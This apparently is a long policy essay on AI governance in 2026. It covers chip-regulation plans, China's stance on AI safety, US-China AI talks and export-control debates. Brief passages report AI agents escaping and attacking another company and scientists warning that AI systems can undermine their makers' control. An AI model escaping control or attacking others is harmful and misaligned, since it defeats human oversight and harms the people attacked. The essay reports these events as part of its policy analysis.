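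Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by listing the rules that AI 2040 would impose. Chip factories, large customers and datacentres would register and accept inspections, and datacentres that trained AI would publish basic facts about their work. America already regulates medicines such as Xanax in a similar way, and this annoys doctors and patients but hasn't made the country a police state. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check some customers' identities and physical security, and hardly anyone objected.

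Ordinary people could keep their computers. Training one frontier model on linked consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of these devices doubled, governments might have to tax them or require chips that couldn't train AI. The plan would also ban new open-weight models, which the post concedes is a real loss of freedom. The post also warns that a government might adopt that ban but ignore the requirement to share algorithms, which is meant to keep power from concentrating.

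MIRI's treaty would go further by restricting what scientists may study and tracking those who could break the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They think racing is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and requiring several countries to share control.

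Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, the world would accept the surveillance long before it faced the danger. Shared control would make it harder for one government to turn the system against another, but it would give less protection to a Chinese or American scientist whose own government called their work forbidden AI research. If the research ban failed and dangerous AI became possible on ordinary computers, governments could keep enforcing the treaty only by monitoring people's homes, which MIRI itself considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

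## Whether China would agree to restrain its frontier AI

Every plan for an agreement needs China to sign it and then keep it. People who argue about whether China is "willing" may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Do Chinese leaders believe that people could lose control of AI?
2. Would they accept limits on China's frontier AI?
3. Would they accept limits that left China second to America?
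4. Would they keep to the limits after signing?

Whether Chinese leaders would sign an agreement may not depend only on whether they fear losing control of AI. A leader who thought loss of control was science fiction might still sign in exchange for chips, or to make war less likely. Another might refuse despite fearing it, because he feared American domination more.

### What Chinese officials write about loss of control

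In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asked developers to always keep AI under human control. Two weeks later China joined America, Britain and others in warning, in the Bletchley Declaration, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, even by accident.

A national standards committee described the danger in more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But companies are not required to follow the framework.

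Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. At the same session he asked for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning foreigners couldn't cut China off from them. Chinese officials also use "controllable" to mean political control over what chatbots tell people. So an official who promises controllable AI may not be thinking about the danger that worries Yudkowsky or Amodei.

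The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, calls for risk assessments, safety testing and the sharing of information about threats. It also calls for more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI, and sets no limit on AI's capabilities.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

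Chinese officials clearly know the argument about loss of control, but it is much harder to tell whether Xi believes it strongly enough to give anything up. In September 2026, he stood beside Trump and promised to keep AI under human control. Roytburg noticed that the promise nearly repeated what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. It also repeated Xi's own initiative from 2023, so it isn't evidence that he had recently become more worried.

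### Scientists and companies

Chinese scientists have been blunter. Since October 2023, some of them have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI, including one that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later has a similar purpose.

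At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others warned that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. They asked governments to agree on red lines that each could verify. Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, is one of China's most eminent computer scientists. Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. Another participant, Xue Lan, has led an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

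These people can probably get Chinese officials to listen to them. But the organisers invite scientists who already take the danger seriously, so the statements don't show what most Chinese researchers think. They also don't commit the government to anything.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already joined Western companies in promising to publish, by February 2025, the level of risk at which it would stop developing a model, but it missed that deadline.

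In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and sets yellow lines, at which a developer should be more cautious, and red lines, at which it should stop. The laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models and found that some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one.

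This shows that China has people who could help write and check an agreement, but not that the leading companies would slow down.

### The limits China already imposes

The Chinese government can restrain its technology companies when it wants to. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week, at great cost to some of the country's biggest companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to test most public chatbots and then register them with the internet regulator. The main testing standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

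None of these rules limits how much compute a company can use for training or how capable a model can become. The government is instead promoting wider use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could pursue these targets with today's models while halting work on stronger ones, but no Chinese official has publicly proposed this.

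Open-weight models would be a particular difficulty. China uses them to build goodwill abroad, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. AI 2040's plan would ban new ones, which would hurt Chinese developers more than the American companies that keep their best models closed. China would also have an ally in Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to Roytburg, Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them for defence, so it used a Chinese open model.

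### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed.

Trump and Xi restarted the AI talks between their governments at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Diplomats and science officials had run the earlier talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators were now in charge. The scholars thought this was practical because the trade teams met often. They also expected it to turn the conversation towards trade and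 export controls.

In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed the US had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

The AI dialogue began on 20 September, during trade talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned it in one sentence at the end of a report about trade. Bessent said America had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

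Trump seemed less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

The summit still produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

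Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would tell the other. The leaders also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

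### Trump's refusal

On 26 September, the day Xi arrived home, Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, such as climate change. Asked about cooperation with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Trump repeated this on 29 September, hours before he and six technology companies signed the White House accord. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that heavy regulation would make the US lose the race to China.

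Trump's refusal didn't cancel the dialogue or the incident channel. His administration was willing to exchange information with China but not to let an agreement slow American companies down. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't offer to slow AI development or ask China to.

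### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent described the agreement imprecisely. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The broader version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the narrower one would allow it as long as a person had approved the operation.

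The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He may have agreed to more in private, but if China hasn't confirmed the wording of the agreement, it will be hard to accuse China of breaking the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

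Even a precise promise about military decisions would not restrain frontier AI, because a country could keep people in charge of every missile and still train a superintelligence as quickly as possible. The agreement matters more as a sign that the two leaders can accept the same rule when neither loses an advantage by doing so.

### Chinese answers to Anthropic

China's most direct response to a proposal for slowing down came two days after Amodei published his September essay. In it, he called for global coordination as a last step and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as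 White House policy.

The *Global Times*, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party, asked three researchers for comment:

- Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile. He complained that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but wanted to slow China down and widen America's lead first.
- Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
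- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Xiang has a point, since Amodei would ask China to join a slowdown after years of American efforts to keep it behind. The response therefore shows that Beijing dislikes this package, but reveals little about whether it would accept equal limits without tighter chip controls. The researchers were also speaking to a party newspaper, where they were unlikely to praise an American plan to contain China.

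Fudan University scholars had already responded at greater length to Anthropic's June offer of a conditional pause, in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They note that Anthropic published the offer three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares, and released two new models the following week. They suggest that warnings about powerful AI also advertise the power of Anthropic's AI to investors. They add that Anthropic's rules against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons mainly protect Americans, and that the company reportedly sent engineers to help the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations.

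Much of this resembles what David Sacks and other American critics say about Anthropic. The scholars' practical objections matter more for an agreement. They think companies could hide training inside private datacentres, and that AI would change several times while diplomats were negotiating. They also say thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI, so a pause couldn't cover everyone.

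The last objection is weaker for frontier AI, because few of those developers have enough chips to train a leading model. The first two are similar to the concerns of Western experts on verification. But the Fudan University scholars also doubt that any major country would restrict itself voluntarily. If Chinese officials share that view, they will expect America to cheat, and better inspection equipment might do more to change their minds than another warning about extinction.

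### Would China accept second place?

Some agreements would keep China behind America and others would let it catch up. The table shows what would happen if America began with a six-month lead, both countries normally advanced at the same speed and neither cheated.

| Agreement | What happens to China's position |
|---|---|
| Both stop training new models | It stays behind for as long as the halt lasts |
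| Both advance at half speed | It takes 12 months instead of six to reach America's present level |
| Both stop at a ceiling that America would reach in a year | It draws level after 18 months |
| America stops alone | It draws level after six months |

If the United States and China slowed down at the same rate, China would spend twice as long behind. A common ceiling would eventually make the countries equal, so China has more reason to accept one, while Americans who want to keep a lead have more reason to object. AI 2040's plan would give China parity for most of the 2030s, while MIRI's treaty would leave America's existing models ahead.

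Nuclear weapons offer the closest precedent. For decades China was content with a few hundred warheads while America and Russia had thousands, but it never signed a treaty committing it to a smaller arsenal than theirs. When the first Trump administration wanted China to join arms control talks in 2020, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong replied that China would be happy to join if America reduced its arsenal to China's level. China has since enlarged its arsenal. This history suggests that Beijing can accept a weaker position by choice, but would resist a treaty that made it permanent.

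An agreement on AI could be even harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, so China could accept having fewer than its rivals. If Chinese leaders believed that a rival's six-month lead in AI could overcome their deterrent, they would have much more reason to reject a halt that preserved that lead. They would find a halt easier to accept if they thought, as Bauschard does, that a small lead in models makes little difference.

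### Would China keep its word?

China's record on other agreements is mixed. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied. Spies could see some of the hacking, but the two governments had no agreed way to settle what the evidence proved.

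A case from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

An AI agreement could fail in either way. Smugglers and private companies might break the rules without Beijing's knowledge, as the foam factories apparently did, and the government might stop them if another country produced good evidence. But a secret state project would be more like the hacking, because the government would be hiding it and gaining from it. A hidden datacentre would also be harder to detect than CFC-11, which drifts across borders to where foreign scientists can measure it.

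China would have similar doubts about America. In its June offer, Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. The treaty's inspections were effective for years, but America withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

### The case that China wants relief, not restraint

Sceptics think Beijing talks about AI safety in the hope of getting better chips. They can point out that trade negotiators run the dialogue, and that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Chinese officials want rules that give every country access to AI, and they have never publicly offered to give up a capability. China would also gain if talk of slowing down affected only America.

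China's behaviour fits this theory well, but not perfectly. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could already buy with a licence, because it wanted to develop its own. Xi also didn't make safety talks conditional on chips. The Commerce Department announced tighter restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips remained unresolved there. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. Such a call commits China to little, but he could have refused to discuss coordination until America backed down.

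A government can fear losing control of AI and also want chips, just as Amodei wants to make AI safer and also wants his company to succeed. The second motive doesn't prove the first is false. If Chinese leaders have both motives, they will naturally ask for chips while discussing safety. America could offer chips in return for inspections, though it would then give up some of the advantage that export controls protect.

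### The reply that nobody has asked America either

People who want an agreement answer that American willingness is at least as doubtful. Within a week of hosting Xi, Trump called the danger a hoax, said he wouldn't slow AI down and refused to govern it with Xi. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. If a Chinese leader had said the same things, American sceptics would cite them as proof that China would never agree.

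Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on frontier AI to the other, so neither has had to accept or refuse one. Trump's claim that China shared his position may have been partly right, since Xi's promise to keep AI under human control didn't commit him to slowing its development.

Many Americans think China wants a slowdown so that it can catch up, while the Chinese commentators who attacked Amodei think America wants one so that it can stay ahead. In a trust dilemma, these suspicions are enough to keep both countries racing.

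The reply shows that America is unwilling, but that doesn't make China any more willing, and an agreement is harder to reach if both would refuse than if only one would. America's refusal might not last, though. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and Trump's successor could make an offer that he won't. Chinese leaders don't face elections, so a change in their position would probably depend more on an accident, their own scientists or a better offer. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is similarly cautious about both leaders but doesn't rule them out.

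### What would change people's minds

Sceptics should become more hopeful if China gave something up for no obvious commercial benefit. It could publicly stop a leading Chinese company from training a model, citing the risk of losing control. It could let foreign inspectors count the chips in one large datacentre, or offer to discuss a common ceiling without asking for chips first. Another speech about human control would not be enough, because China has been giving such speeches since 2023.

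People who expect China to cooperate should become less hopeful if it rejected a specific offer of equal limits, with a ceiling China could reach and no new chip controls. They should also become less hopeful if America restricted its own companies, as Kokotajlo suggests, and China responded by speeding up. Evidence of a secret Chinese state project would be an even stronger reason to doubt that China would cooperate.

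Most of these tests require America to make an offer first. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, suggests that the September dialogue start smaller, with the two countries defining urgent safety concerns together and sharing research. Amodei made a similar proposal to the Security Council, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, a step every country has reason to support.

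The incident channel could provide evidence sooner and would require little from either government. If agents at a Chinese company escaped and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July, Beijing would have to choose between warning Washington and hiding the accident. Washington would face the same choice after the next American accident. A government that hides an accident is unlikely to let inspectors into its datacentres.

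## Chip export controls and the quarrel over Anthropic's advocacy

Chips are probably the most valuable thing America could offer China in a negotiation over AI. Many people who want America to keep its lead would rather withhold them whatever China does. Anthropic has argued for this since January 2025, and its campaign has annoyed China scholars, chip sellers and some of the people who want an agreement.

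### The rules at the end of 2026

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of just under 16,000.

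Trump loosened the export controls in August 2025, letting Nvidia and AMD sell weaker chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that he seemed to be using the controls for economic dealmaking. In December he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China too.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. BIS used to presume it would refuse such sales, but it now considers each application separately if the chip scores below 21,000. The seller has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as America does. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to stop unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

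Beijing then became the bigger obstacle. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, China let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. It adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

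So far, the legal chip trade has mattered less than the debate over it. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, so that quarter's sales can't account for most of the chips in Hong Kong. Those 80,000 would be about an eighth of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

In November Washington tightened the rules on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop them using datacentres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details:

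- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a datacentre needs a licence if they know it will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP, wherever in the world it is.
- Datacentres that already do this have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.
- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

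Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At half speed, a cluster that size would take about four months to match the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for experiments and ordinary business, but not enough to train a frontier model.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* appeared in January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors. He disagreed with the many people who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, because its low cost was roughly what he expected from the industry's usual progress. He thought that building AI smarter than almost everyone would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and that the controls could determine whether China had it too. He worried mainly about military power and said little about using a lead to slow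 AI development.

That December, Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly. Trump announced the H200 sales within days. In January, five days after the new licensing policy took effect, Amodei told an interviewer at Davos that selling the chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison works only if the chips would help China build something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, which his opponents dispute.

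*2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 paper, describes two ways the next two years could go. In the first, Washington tightens the controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, Washington does nothing or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Because Chinese companies can use American chips at home, they can export their own older chips to datacentres in poorer countries.

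To reach the first outcome, Anthropic asks the government to spend more on catching smugglers, restrict rented computing, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American companies to share information about them. It also asks the government to promote American AI abroad.

In the September essay that called for pacing, Amodei repeated the main request, that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", Stan reported. The November rule gave him much of what he wanted on rented computing, though companies can still apply for licences to sell H200s.

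### Room to slow down

Anthropic's safety argument is that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a long lead can delay a model without losing first place. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

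Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, connects this argument to Amodei's proposed speed limit. If AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, America can accept one only if China slows down too. Export controls are attractive because they could slow China without its consent.

Rhodium also estimates how far they would do so by comparing two policies. Under a policy of deals, Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud providers. The alternative is strict enforcement, in which Washington also withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American compute as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use. The last column converts the difference between the policies into months in the same way as the earlier estimate of America's lead in compute, with and without an allowance for better methods.

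| Year | China's own chip production | Gap with deals | Gap with strict enforcement | Lead gained by enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Still small | 7 times | 12 times | 3–5 months |
| 2030 | Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 6–10 months |
| 2030 | Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 2–4 months |

These rough conversions suggest that tougher controls would gain months rather than the few years Amodei hoped for in January, though months can still matter. If controls extend a six-month lead to ten months and researchers spend all ten on alignment, their chance of success in the earlier model rises from 10% to 15% when alignment takes five years on average, and from 63% to 81% when it takes six months. Controls therefore help most if alignment is fairly easy. They don't help if American companies use the extra months to compete with one another.

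### The charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote the best-known attack on the May paper. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he questions seven of its assumptions, starting with its date for transformative AI. Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027 when he wrote about DeepSeek, and the May paper puts it in 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him the whole time that AGI is two years away.

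Ding also doubts Anthropic's claim that armies could put new AI abilities into use "in weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, including electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers building a product with code written entirely by AI had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up the results. Ding also does not think China would adopt AI faster than America, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

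Timing matters because export controls have drawbacks that grow slowly, such as encouraging China to make its own chips. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, those drawbacks may outweigh a few years' advantage.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its forecast moved by only a year or two, and that AI now does much of the work of building its successors. One reader complained that Ding, in his post, hardly considered the possibility that AI might improve very rapidly. His history is also more relevant to Anthropic's military argument than to its safety argument, because a company could lose control of a superintelligence in its own datacentre long before most businesses or armies had learned to use one.

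In a footnote, Ding says he isn't convinced by the argument that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes a passage from Armstrong and colleagues on how their results change with the level of capability. That passage is about adding teams to a race, not about the size of the lead. In their model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer when everyone knows how big it is. Later work by Stafford and colleagues supports Ding better, because it showed that a fairly capable and very hostile country may gamble if it is losing.

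His stronger complaint is that the paper offers only two futures. It has no scenario in which America leads by two years and wastes the time, or in which both countries agree to slow down while their models are close in capability.

### Whether controls feed the race and sour talks

Ding also says that if Anthropic really wants to work with China on safety, it should admit that tighter controls will make this harder. The Chinese commerce ministry's angry response to Amodei's September essay supports Ding's point.

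Anthropic answers that talks go best when America has a large advantage, because a country with a strong lead has more influence over how others develop AI. The Shenzhen summit took place days after Washington announced the new rule, which is some evidence that controls and talks can coexist. But China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America was also about to expire.

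Neither leader gave up much in Shenzhen, so the meeting isn't evidence of how export controls would affect talks about a real limit on AI. Controls would probably do more harm to those talks, because a government considering whether to stop training frontier models has to believe that the other side wants safety and not just victory.

Export controls can also make a treaty harder to verify. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them from reaching China, using location checks that closely resemble those treaty inspectors might use. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. If location checks are first used to enforce an American embargo, China will be less willing to accept them later as a neutral part of a treaty.

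### China's own chips

Chip sellers make a different complaint. Huang argued for years that controls push China towards self-reliance, and that America would have more influence over China if China depended on American chips. A Chinese state newspaper makes much the same argument. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips, though they admit that tighter controls could limit China's access to advanced computing.

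Anthropic replies that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls. The controls have also held those programmes back. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* points out that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said his company's problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

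The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong complicate both sides' arguments. Beijing is turning chips away while its companies are short of computing power, which undercuts the claim that selling chips keeps China dependent. Before the licences existed, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had complained that America was getting little in return for chips that China didn't want. But Beijing might have been less determined to do without American chips if America had not cut off the supply in 2022, and there is no way to test this.

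The objection is much weaker against controls on chipmaking equipment, because a country that buys the machines can eventually stop buying chips. Someone who wants China to stay dependent should therefore be even keener than Anthropic to withhold the machines. Rhodium projects that, under strict enforcement, America's advantage in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly but only fivefold if it grows quickly.

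In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) take a position between selling freely and selling nothing. They argue that current rules aim to keep China's chips a generation behind, but should aim to keep America's total compute ahead. Many older chips can do more than a few new ones, so limiting the total compute sold to China would protect the lead better. It would also let America sell some chips, which might keep China a little dependent on them.

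### What Anthropic gains

Many critics think Anthropic has a simpler, commercial motive. Its customers might switch to cheap Chinese models, so it gains from anything that makes those models worse. It also needs huge numbers of chips, which are easier for American companies to get when fewer go to China. Anthropic would also profit if the government promoted American AI abroad. Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

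Ding adds that Anthropic employs several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, and that other experts who might criticise the company hope to work there. He also finds it odd that Anthropic complains about copying, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

Anthropic can point to actions that cost it money. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to refuse majority-Chinese-owned customers anywhere in the world. In his remark at Davos, Amodei attacked the plans of Nvidia, a major supplier that had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Opponents of the controls also have interests of their own, as Huang spent months lobbying for the H200 sales.

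The company's interest is a good reason to check its figures and look for options it leaves out, such as the missing scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the controls fail. Governments and think tanks that own no shares in Anthropic also favour the controls, and the estimates of China's chip shortage come partly from Chinese executives, who don't want a shortage.

### A split among people who want an agreement

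People who want to coordinate with China are also divided over chip controls. Some support the controls because the few companies that make an embargo possible would also make a treaty easier to verify. MIRI's draft treaty would deny chips to countries that refused to join. Controls also give America something to trade, since it can offer to lift them.

Others expect controls to make verification harder. Each year of controls gives China more reason to build its own factories, where foreign inspectors can't count the chips produced. Controls also lead to smuggling, and a company that hides smuggled chips from American investigators now would have the same reason to hide them from a treaty's inspectors. Licensed sales, by contrast, leave records. The January policy requires the seller to identify the buyer and list Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely, which is a small start on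 the register that AI 2040's plan would require.

Supporters of a pause also disagree about America's intentions. Some say export controls would be useful leverage if America were trying to bring a reluctant China into a shared halt. But the Biden administration had no such plan when it introduced the controls, and Trump has said he doesn't want one, so they are part of the race.

### Threatening to tighten

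In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say America should therefore offer a mutual slowdown and be prepared to throttle China if it refuses. They would use the threat of controls to get China to agree, whereas Amodei wants the controls in place whether or not China cooperates.

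This is a real difference, because a threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by doing what America asks. Suppose tighter controls would cost China K, and accepting the deal would cost it G. America tightens with probability p if China refuses and with probability q if China accepts. China does better to accept when

(p − q) × K > G.

Suppose tighter controls would set China back six months, and America is 90% likely to tighten them if China refuses a deal but 20% likely if it accepts. Refusing then sets China back an extra 4.2 months on average, so it should accept any deal that would set it back less than that. If America is 90% likely to tighten the controls whatever China does, China gains nothing by accepting, however far the controls would set it back.

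A permanent control is useless as a threat. It may still be worth having for the time it gains, but each official who says America must never sell China good chips makes a bargain harder.

The record suggests that p and q are not far apart. Six weeks after Salib and Goldstein published their proposal, Washington carried out a large part of such a threat by restricting rented computing, without first asking for an AI deal. Trump can also be unpredictably lenient. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He said he understood both sides.

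Congress could make the controls harder for a president to bargain away. The House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. Such laws would make a threat to withhold chips more credible, but they would make Beijing doubt that a president could deliver the chips he promised.

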